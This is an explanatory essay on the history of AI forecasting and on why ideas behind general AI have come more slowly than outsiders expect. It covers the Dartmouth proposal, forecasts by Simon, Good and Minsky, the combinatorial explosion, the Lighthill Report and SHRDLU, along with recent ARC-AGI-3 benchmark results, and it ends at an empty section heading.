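# Why progress on the ideas behind general AI has been slower than outsiders expect

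## What does "it shouldn't be that hard" claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers have been trying to build one since the mid-1950s. Many outsiders reason that this should not be so difficult, because the human brain already does these tasks, the necessary parts sound simple, and clever people have had seventy years to work on it. "It shouldn't be that hard" is a label for that reasoning. Physicists, programmers, philosophers and investors have defended parts of it, and some have drawn opposite conclusions from the same premises.

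Definitions of AGI differ, and whether anyone has built one can depend on which definition is used. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) uses the term for systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, an organisation that publishes tests of machine reasoning, instead defines AGI by its ability to learn, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

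Three more terms recur in the debate. A system's architecture is its design: its parts, how they connect and what each computes. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run the system. Scaling means improving a system by training a larger version on more data with more compute. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the AI company OpenAI, said in a comment reproduced by Willison (2024) that he once would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. He said GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, then showed that simply training a bigger model of this kind improved its performance on many practical tasks. Better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity", he said, though possibly not forever.

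### Progress in ideas and progress in capability

Karpathy was describing gains that needed no new idea. Conceptual progress means new ideas about how to build or train an intelligent system, while capability progress means improvement in what systems can do, whatever the cause.

Bayesian networks, which became established in the 1980s, are an example of conceptual progress. Suppose a program has to reason about twenty facts, each true or false. A full table of probabilities needs an entry for every combination, which is more than a million entries (2^20). In a Bayesian network, the programmer draws arrows from each fact to the facts it directly influences and records probabilities only for those direct influences. If no fact has more than two arrows pointing into it, eighty numbers are enough (20 × 2^2). The saving comes from the representation and would be the same on any computer. The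 LessWrong commentary *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* cites the wider family of such methods in reply to the physicist David Deutsch, who had written that the field had made no progress at all.

A good example of capability progress without a new idea about building or training a model comes from July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with two features switched on. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from request to request. The other, compaction, condensed long histories so the model could keep using them. With both on, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had passed the first.

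ARC-AGI-3 tests a system by putting it into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve every game. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. On 3 September ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions it applies to every company's models. The model scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own features for managing context, and in a run with those features it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

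Anyone who says in late 2026 that AI is progressing slowly needs to explain what they mean, because capability has clearly not been slow to improve. The claim that ideas have progressed slowly is separate and needs its own evidence, since a jump in scores doesn't show how many new ideas went into it.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the reasoning is this:

1. Human brains are physical objects and they are general. At least one working design for a general intelligence therefore exists.
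2. Evolution found that design without planning or understanding anything, so the design cannot be very intricate.
3. The parts of such a system (memory, prediction, planning, learning from reward) are each simple enough to describe in a paragraph.
4. Able people with large budgets have worked on the problem since the 1950s.

Therefore somebody should have found it by now.

Deutsch, who helped to found the theory of quantum computation, defended the first step in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He relies on the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with the right program and enough time and memory can imitate any physical object in as much detail as one likes. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does. The argument establishes that an AGI is possible, but not how much time and memory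 the program would need or how long people will take to find it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec went further, comparing intelligence with flight in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he argued that nature's several examples of intelligence should likewise make us confident of matching them "in short order". Shulman and Bostrom split this argument, an example of the second step, into two inferences. The first is that because evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was "non-hard" for evolution. The second is that it is therefore not extremely difficult for engineers.

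The problem with the inference about evolution is that observers exist only where intelligence has evolved. Even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced human-level intelligence, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced it, just as they would if intelligence arose almost everywhere. How much this matters depends on unsettled questions about how observers should reason from their own existence. On one common set of assumptions, the objection loses its force. On the main alternatives, Shulman and Bostrom conclude, the record of life on Earth is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, though it rules out many of the ways it could be hard. They still think evolution's success should raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible, but this is a much weaker conclusion than Moravec's.

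Inferring from evolution's success that engineers can succeed too requires a separate reason for optimism about engineers. Engineers could not easily avoid this problem by repeating evolution's search on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that directly simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. Japan's K computer, the most powerful machine at the time, managed 10^16. A human designer could skip much of evolution's wasted effort, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

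A blind process that keeps each small improvement can produce something extremely complicated, such as the immune system, so the popular version is also wrong to assume that whatever evolution found cannot be very intricate. People who believe the design is simple therefore also rely on other evidence, chiefly the small size of the human genome and the uniform look of the brain's cortex.

The easiest way to see why the third step is persuasive is to try it. For memory, a program could store what has happened and fetch the records most like the present situation. For prediction, it could predict the next observation, compare the prediction with what arrives, and adjust its numbers to reduce the error. To plan, it could use the predictor to work out where each available action would lead, and each action after that, then pick the sequence that ends best. To learn from reward, it could make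 the choices that came before a good outcome more likely next time. Someone who has never programmed can follow all of these descriptions.

John Carmack, the programmer known for the video game *Doom*, holds a strong version of this view. In a 2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he said that the field's recent advances came from a handful of relatively simple ideas and that perhaps half a dozen insights were still missing. He expects an AGI to take a few tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could write, compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome browser. Sam Altman made a similar suggestion before he co-founded OpenAI, writing in his 2015 blog posts *Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* that human intelligence might well emerge from a small number of algorithms running with a lot of compute.

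But Carmack also said that nobody yet has the final synthesis of the different kinds of learning. This is a large concession, because a list of parts leaves out the architecture that connects them. It can leave out the amount of computation needed, too. With ten actions available at each turn, there are ten billion possible ten-move plans, and the one-sentence recipe for planning doesn't explain how to avoid checking them all. A short program can also take a long time to find. Carmack estimated in Dallas Innovates that GPT-3's core logic is only thousands of lines long, yet the model arrived more than sixty years after researchers took up the problem.

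People both inside and outside the field have supported the fourth step. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that no one was any better at programming an AGI than the computing pioneer Alan Turing would have been. Altman made a milder claim in his 2015 posts. He wrote that researchers had made little progress in forty years on the parts that seem really hard, such as learning and creativity, while basic search with a lot of compute had worked better than expected.

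Relying on this premise, though, means assuming that each year and each dollar produced the same amount of searching. Carmack gave Dallas Innovates two reasons to doubt that. Some work from the 1970s to the 1990s came to nothing because the researchers had only one-megahertz computers, so a decade of effort then could test far less than a decade can now. He also worries that companies will spend money raised for AGI on the first profitable product along the way. This step depends on the budget for finding out how general intelligence works, which is much smaller than the budget for AI as a whole.

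### What people conclude from it

When Deutsch and Carmack spoke, they agreed that nobody had built an AGI. That claim and the four premises cannot all be true, and people disagree about which to reject.

Carmack concluded that an outsider has a real chance. He told Dallas Innovates that the leading laboratories hire from one pool of academic researchers and all move in the same direction. He compared himself to a random starting point in a search, useful because nobody knows whether the main group is searching near the answer. He put the chance of clear signs of AGI by 2030 at about 60 per cent and his own chance of finding it at a couple of per cent, and he said it would be hubristic to promise to get there first. Even the best-known advocate of the outsider's route considers it unlikely to succeed but worth trying because the reward would be so large.

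Deutsch thinks the field is looking in the wrong place. He agrees that the answer cannot be all that difficult and that a single idea may be missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". In his Oxford Martin School essay, he argues that a general intelligence is general because it can create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he says people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He thinks researchers who build machines to turn experiences and rewards into behaviour are working on something else, so he rejects the usual list of parts, including learning from reward. Carmack starts from nearly the same premises but expects the field to reach general AI with the tools of deep learning (training many-layered networks of simple units on data).

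Deutsch's position also makes it very hard for any result to count as progress. According to a summary of a later talk, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he holds that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" and that AGI is inevitable but very hard. On that view, neither Bayesian networks nor the scores on ARC-AGI-3 would count as progress. This standard is too strict for testing whether ideas have come slowly, because it decides the answer before anyone looks at the record.

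Others conclude that machines cannot think at all. Deutsch counts the philosopher John Searle among them. Searle pointed out that people once compared the mind to steam engines and telegraph systems, and he regarded the computer as the latest such metaphor. Deutsch replies that universality is not a metaphor, because it follows from the known laws of physics. A simpler reply is that Searle's best-known doubt is about whether a program that behaved intelligently would have a mind, whereas AGI, in the sense of a machine that can learn and do what people can, is defined by what the machine does. One can therefore accept Searle's doubt and still keep the first step.

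Since September 2026, another possible reply has been that somebody has already found it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era after scoring 99.9 per cent on a test run by ARC Prize. The article attributes the score to the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can reach and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is not claiming AGI, since the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks.

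One answer is that the premises are roughly true but the conclusion does not follow. A working design can exist, be short enough for one person to type, consist of parts that anyone can describe, and still take generations to find.

### Who counts as an outsider

An outsider here is someone who judges AI without having built AI systems. Members of the public mostly see finished products and news reports, so they judge AI by what it can do, and a talkative chatbot may impress them more than a better training method would. Scientists from other fields judge it by the principles of their own. Deutsch, for example, argues from physics and the philosophy of science, and he could make his case without examining any particular program.

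Software engineers are the most interesting group, because they can read the code. Carmack spent a week rebuilding the basic methods himself. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave him a list of about forty papers and told him they contained 90 per cent of what mattered. An engineer who does this rightly concludes that the successful methods are short and comprehensible. But the list omits the equally comprehensible methods that failed, and this very likely affects his sense of how many insights remain.

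Carmack stopped being an outsider and founded a company, Keen Technologies. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises a talk about his work there, which covered fundamental problems that remain unsolved. He had built a robot that plays a real Atari console through a camera and a mechanical joystick, because he thinks researchers are too comfortable with simulations that wait for the program to move. People inside the field have made the argument too, including Moravec, who built robots for a living.

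### Where the argument can be tested

If AGI is defined by what a machine can do, little of the dispute is about the premise that brains are physical and general. The premise about evolution depends on whether anything known about the brain shows that the missing idea is simple. The premise about simple parts can be checked against history, because programmers built planners that worked on small problems and then tried them on larger ones, and people who had plausible architectures built them. The claim also raises the question of whether people can tell in advance which abilities will be hard to build.

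Seventy years of able work is a claim about the historical record, so checking it means comparing the founders' forecasts with what happened, separating the gains that came from new ideas from those that came from compute and data, and asking whether the field passed over better ideas, as Deutsch and Carmack both suspect. The label also rests on the assumption that outsiders expect faster progress than researchers do, which surveys can check.

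## What did the founders of AI forecast, and how wrong were they?

The people who founded AI research also expected it to go quickly. On 31 August 1955, four of them asked for money to hold a summer study at Dartmouth College on a subject they called "artificial intelligence". They were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the statistical theory of information.

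### The Dartmouth summer

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people could in principle describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". They proposed that ten people spend two months trying to make machines use language, form abstract concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. With the right scientists, they expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these within the summer.

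The founders promised one advance, not a finished machine. They were bolder about what stood in the way. They conceded that existing computers might be too slow, and have too little memory, to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said the "major obstacle" was their own inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. If that was right, the field mainly lacked ideas, which ten clever people might well supply in a summer, though they could not have built much faster computers in that time.

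Little came of the meeting itself. McCarthy (1987), writing from memory in *The Dartmouth Conference*, said the Rockefeller Foundation granted $7,500 of the $15,000 requested. The money came in December, after most people had made plans for the summer. Some invitees never came, and almost all the others made short visits that did not all overlap, so there was "no real joint work". Only two groups brought results from working programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had one that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had one that learned to play checkers. McCarthy traced some later results to the meeting, including a geometry-proving program, which IBM had by 1959, and his own programming language, Lisp.

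In 1987 McCarthy thought that the group should have waited until the summer of 1957 to hold the workshop. But in 2006 he told a conference that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the remark in a study for the funder Open Philanthropy. He traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources to see whether the field deserved its reputation for hype.

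### Simon's ten years

The most precise of the early forecasts came from Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. On 14 November 1957 he addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, in a talk that he had prepared with Newell. The published version is Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Simon predicted four things within ten years:

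- A computer would be world chess champion, if the rules let it compete.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would be expressed in terms of computer programs.

He also told his audience that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

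Simon had some evidence for his forecasts, but he extrapolated too far from it. Besides his own theorem prover, he could point to a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music in the style of Palestrina, and another that designed small electric motors from a customer's specifications. He also warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

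Only the chess prediction came true on a clear date. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the speech, on vastly more powerful hardware. The victory also meant less than the founders would have expected, because Deep Blue could only play chess. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess would have reached the core of human intellect and could then apply the same principles elsewhere.

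The other three predictions are harder to score, because Simon did not specify what would make a theorem important or which critics would have to like the music. Simon judged his own record generously. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) cites a 1994 interview in which he said that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four.

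### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon also made one of the most quoted forecasts of the period, writing in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate what he meant, and finds it unclear that Simon was predicting human-level AI at all, because in the same passage Simon discussed which jobs people would keep. Simon relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it, even if someone else is better at everything. He expected people to keep jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service.

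The passage limits the forecast about jobs much more than the forecast about what machines could do. Comparative advantage determines who gets a job, so a job can go to a person even if a machine does it better than anyone. In an essay of the same year, which Langlois quotes, Simon imagines computers that match executives in quality but make investment decisions a hundred times faster and handle employees' grievances ten times faster. The executives would then handle the grievances, despite being slower at it.

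Langlois also quotes stronger claims from that essay. Simon expected machines to be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than twenty-five years". He thought it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. He added that replacing eyes, hands and legs was much further off, which is hard to reconcile with "any and all". Even so, the familiar view that Simon expected machines to match human thinking very soon seems about right. His economic forecasts were more accurate than his technological ones, and Langlois judged in 2002 that the essay's predictions about the division of work had held up remarkably well.

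### Good and Minsky

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, kept giving new dates, so his forecasts show how one optimist's expectations changed. The first appeared in Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a paper based on a lecture at IBM. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He gave this estimate without knowing which features the machine needed. In the same paper he listed more than a dozen facts about the brain, from its vast number of neurons to the apparent randomness of its local wiring, and asked how much importance a designer should attach to each.

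In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and causing an explosive development in science, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with the intelligence of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. This is another version of the argument from evolution, and it works only if the time a step took in evolution indicates how hard it will be to engineer.

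Good said that he might be wrong, and that people might then have to settle for machines that searched through information, translated languages and wrote uninspired music and poetry at great speed. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than the 1978 date he had given eight years before.

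Minsky was vaguer, writing in 1961, at the age of 33, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". The word "may" makes this a modest claim, but no machine had surpassed human general intelligence when he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote more confidently that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

He also still held the Dartmouth view that programs were the main obstacle. In a 1961 panel discussion, he said an IBM 704 with more memory might still be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone from 2015 is 2.9 million times faster than that computer.

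Minsky may never have made the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had told him there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied it at the time, reportedly in a long written rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he said Darrach had made the quotation up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely navigate straight corridors, could travel around the moon for months.

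None of this proves that Minsky never said it. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later recalled believing at the time that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for that view is from 1981. The quotation is too doubtful to use as evidence, but even without it, Minsky is on record as expecting success within a generation.

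### The Summer Vision Project

Researchers have to be more specific in a project plan than in a speech. On 7 July 1966 Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated a plan for getting a computer to recognise objects in a camera image. *The summer vision project* (Jayatilaka, 2023) gives the popular version of the story, in which Papert planned to solve most of the open problems in computer vision in one summer.

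In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) described the project as "an attempt to use our summer workers effectively" in building "a significant part of a visual system". He divided the work into ten tasks and assigned people to each. Programs would measure colour and texture, group neighbouring points with similar surfaces into regions, trace each region's boundary, and break it into lines and curves. A final program would match the result against descriptions of known objects. It might recognise a cylinder, for example, from one smooth convex face beside another bounded by two parallel straight lines and two curves.

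The goal for July was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August the group would move on to objects with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. Papert's plan was most optimistic in allowing about a month to get from toy blocks to ordinary household objects.

Leslie Lamport, who was on Papert's list, wrote programs for the project that summer. In a later note, he called his *Summer Vision Programs* memo "of no technical interest". The group was still working on vision more than three years later. The *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), which covers some work up to February 1970, describes that research in detail. The episode is good evidence that able people underestimated how hard vision was, though it only weakly supports the claim that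 they expected to finish the whole subject by September.

### How large was the error?

For chess, the error is easy to measure because everyone agrees when the predicted event happened. For the broader forecasts, a generous date to use is September 2026, when OpenAI declared that the AGI era had begun. If that declaration was premature, the last four ratios below are minimums.

| Forecast | Years allowed | Years taken | Ratio |
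|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer chess champion | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Simon, 1960: any work a person can do | 20 | 66 | 3.3 |
| Good, 1962: machines transform science | 16 | 64 | 4.0 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | about 30 | 59 | 2.0 |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 24 | 56 | 2.3 |

The thirty-year figure for Minsky assumes that this is what he meant by a generation. The comparison is most generous to Good's forecasts, because he was predicting machines well beyond human level. Simon's ten-year forecast for the brain's problem-solving has a ratio above six on the same basis, which is worse than any in the table.

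The founders were therefore mostly wrong by a factor of two to four, or more if AGI has not yet arrived. Errors that large make the forecasts useless for planning a research budget or a career. They are still smaller than in the story people often remember, in which the founders expected a summer's work and it took seventy years. Apart from the disputed quotation in *Life*, none of these forecasts put general AI less than ten years away.

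### Who made it

All the optimists in the table were insiders. Simon and Minsky had built some of the first AI programs and learning machines, and Good had followed the work closely enough to lecture on it at IBM. McCarthy probably belongs with them. Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy set up an AI project at Stanford in 1963 with the goal of full machine intelligence within ten years, a goal that seemed plausible at the time.

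That list is short and may misrepresent the field. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications give no indication of how soon their authors expected human-level machines. He suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write down their expectations.

Shannon was one of those sceptics, despite having signed the Dartmouth proposal. In 1961 he accepted the principle of universality on which Deutsch later relied, that a computer can imitate any other machine. But he pointed out that the imitation might be very slow, and that somebody must first describe the other machine exactly, which nobody could do for the brain. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job, and that it would be very difficult to invent. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people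 were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

At the same 1961 panel discussion, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and was closer to an outsider, gave the more cautious forecast. He opened his lecture by admitting that he was not an expert on computers. He described the limitations of existing programs, and McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Pierce was not persuaded. When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

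Knowledge of a particular task could also make people sceptical. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page quotes someone who recalled seeing the articles behind Simon's chess prediction and laughing "because I knew too much about chess". People tend to remember their doubts more readily once events have proved them right, so this is weaker evidence than Pierce's reply, which was recorded in a transcript.

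Muehlhauser thinks a careful investigator could have avoided the error. He guesses that if he had spent fewer than 15 hours studying the question, mostly by talking with Simon and Minsky, he might have shared their optimism. He thinks more than 40 hours would probably have led him to Shannon's view, especially after the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published his critique in 1965. He admits he cannot know this, because he already knew what happened next when he read the arguments.

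### When the field learned

By 1972 optimism was no longer the majority view. That year, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence answered a survey about when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Twenty-seven per cent chose 20 years or less, 32 per cent chose 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent chose more than 50. The first group was wrong, and few people would say that such a system existed by the second group's deadline of 2022. The respondents do not seem to have been asked how confident they were, and Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

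Histories of the field disagree about whether the 1970s were a slump. Some date the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, to around 1973, when the American defence research agency cut its support and a critical report led Britain to end AI funding at all but two universities. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. There is more agreement that by the early to mid 1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be, as methods that had worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger problems.

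By 1977, McCarthy's public estimate had widened to between five and 500 years. He told a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, and that it would take "1.7 Einsteins" and about a third of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins coming first. He still believed, as he had in 1955, that ideas were the main thing missing, but he was less confident that a small group could produce them on schedule.

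The AI industry boomed in the 1980s, growing from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988. Most of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply the rules a human specialist would use on a narrow subject. One of the first, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed but concludes that investors and companies were mainly excited about these narrow products, not human-level AI. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. All three were based on extrapolating trends in computer power and had little to do with expert systems.

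Older researchers warned younger ones during the boom. At a panel in 1984, near the boom's peak, senior figures urged the field to remember its earlier forecasts, and the moderator, Drew McDermott, introduced the phrase "AI winter" for the collapse he feared. That same year, Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank told *Fortune* that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computing power was cheaper. They said significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming.

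## Why did early programs that solved small problems fail on larger ones?

Early AI programs mostly worked on problems their authors chose. They proved theorems in elementary logic, stacked imaginary blocks and translated Russian sentences into English word by word. Researchers expected to solve harder problems by extending the same methods, but they ran into difficulties that are barely noticeable in small problems but dominate large ones.

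### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon designed the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s to separate the method of solving a problem from the problem's subject. A user gave it a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted moves, called operators. GPS compared its current state with the goal, chose a difference between them and looked for an operator that would reduce it. If that operator did not yet apply, GPS first used the same procedure to reach a state where it did. This method is as easy to describe as any part on the outsider's list.

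In one of the puzzles it solved, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. The difference is the number of people still on the near bank, and the operators are the possible boatloads. Halfway through every solution, two people have to row back together, which undoes the gain from the previous crossing. A program that always had to reduce the difference would get stuck there. But the puzzle has only 32 arrangements of people and boat, so a program that takes a wrong turn has time to go back and try something else.

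Larger problems take more steps, and each step multiplies the number of possibilities. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose there are ten choices at each step and a computer checks a million sequences of choices a second. Checking all 100,000 five-step sequences takes a tenth of a second, but checking all 10^20 twenty-step sequences takes about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time.

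The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb about where to look that often helps but isn't guaranteed to. One example is GPS's preference for moves that reduce the difference. The table shows how long the same computer would need with a heuristic that cut ten choices to three.

| Steps | Ten choices a step | Three choices a step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 3 million years | 58 minutes |
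| 40 | 3 × 10^26 years | 385,000 years |

A good heuristic makes a large difference, but the combinatorial explosion returns on longer problems. A heuristic can also discard the right answer. In chess, for example, giving up the queen is usually a blunder but occasionally brilliant. Newell at first suggested that a program should look for queen sacrifices now and then, at random. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that it should look for them in the positions where they matter, and that nobody had found a heuristic that could identify those positions. Newell wrote in 1962 that most of the problems in organising programs such as GPS remained at least partly unsolved.

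### Lighthill and the replies

Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to advise it on which AI research to fund. He spent two months reading the literature and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he singled out researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion quickly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers.

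Lighthill also considered which programs had succeeded. DENDRAL, which proposed structures for a molecule from mass-spectrometer readings, worked well because its developers had studied that branch of chemistry closely. Chess programs had reached the level of an English county club player, using a formula for judging positions that was based entirely on human experience. Lighthill concluded that programmers were supplying the intelligence and computers the speed. He found programs for one specialised subject somewhat encouraging, but a general-purpose problem solver seemed to him "as remote as ever".

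McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic normally means a device for reducing it. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote in the Lighthill volume that AI would be a dull subject if computers could behave intelligently just by running huge searches. He thought the science lay in finding out how to express knowledge so that it shortens a search, whoever supplied the knowledge. Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers' work without asking for their opinions.

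The replies to Lighthill show that he had discovered nothing new, but they give little evidence that anyone had a general solution to the combinatorial explosion. Sutherland thought progress was speeding up but admitted that no solution was in sight for making a program create its own heuristics. McCarthy conceded that the inventors of several general schemes, including GPS, had believed that any knowledge would fit their scheme, and that this belief had led to published predictions that failed. He still thought somebody would probably invent an adequate general scheme eventually.

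Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, described heuristics as guesses about where to look, such as going first to London on the way from Cambridge to Edinburgh. He cited one general result about them, a proof by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael that a certain search method always finds the shortest route if its guesses about the remaining distance are never too high. The theorem shows how to use good guesses, but programmers still have to find them. Needham doubted that there were many more general results like this to discover.

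McCarthy also reported that in chess, deciding which lines of play to ignore was harder than judging the positions that remained. The first programmers had concentrated on judging positions accurately, but experiments then showed that when a program made a mistake, it had usually never examined the right line of play.

### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at MIT, was the strongest counterexample to Lighthill's pessimism. Lighthill called Winograd's thesis exceptionally good and acknowledged that it had revived the optimism of researchers who would otherwise have agreed with him. SHRDLU took instructions in ordinary English about a simulated table with blocks on it. It stacked blocks on request, queried impossible or ambiguous orders, and answered questions about the table's current or earlier state.

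The order "put the pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that a pyramid standing on a block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go on top of a block already in the box. A program in a world of this kind can tell which is meant by checking its complete and correct record of every object. If no pyramid stands on a block, the order must have the second meaning.

Winograd's program resolved ambiguities by proving theorems about blocks on a table, a method that depends on a record of what is there. Winograd could supply that record because he had invented the table and everything on it. Nobody has such a record of a kitchen or a hospital, where an order may also refer to people's plans, past conversations and objects that nobody thought to list. Even for the table of blocks, Lighthill noted, a large computer running very sophisticated programs was only just sufficient for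 a slow conversation. He expected the combinatorial explosion to make this method unworkable in a much wider world.

The artificial table also removed the problem of seeing. SHRDLU's blocks existed only as statements in the computer, so no program had to find them in a picture. In his reply to Lighthill, Sutherland defended robotics on the grounds that researchers had not realised how messy most images are until they gave machines raw images of real scenes. A picture of a real block can lack lines for some edges and contain lines that aren't edges. A program therefore can't find the lines first and then work out the shapes, because finding the lines requires information about which shapes are plausible. People do this work without noticing, and a researcher who types in the positions of the blocks has already done it for the program.

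Working in a simplified world can be useful. Michie compared the robots of the time to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. But he added that AI's equivalent of aerodynamics was still "at a primitive stage", which weakens the comparison. Aircraft designers can learn from a small model because they have a theory of how its behaviour relates to that of a full-sized aeroplane. Nobody had a comparable theory of how conversations about blocks related to conversations about other subjects.

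The mood at MIT changed within a few years. Muehlhauser quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who found the AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. By the time Hillis joined it as a graduate student, researchers had many new principles and methods, but these didn't seem to work on larger and more complicated problems.

### Translation and the box in the pen

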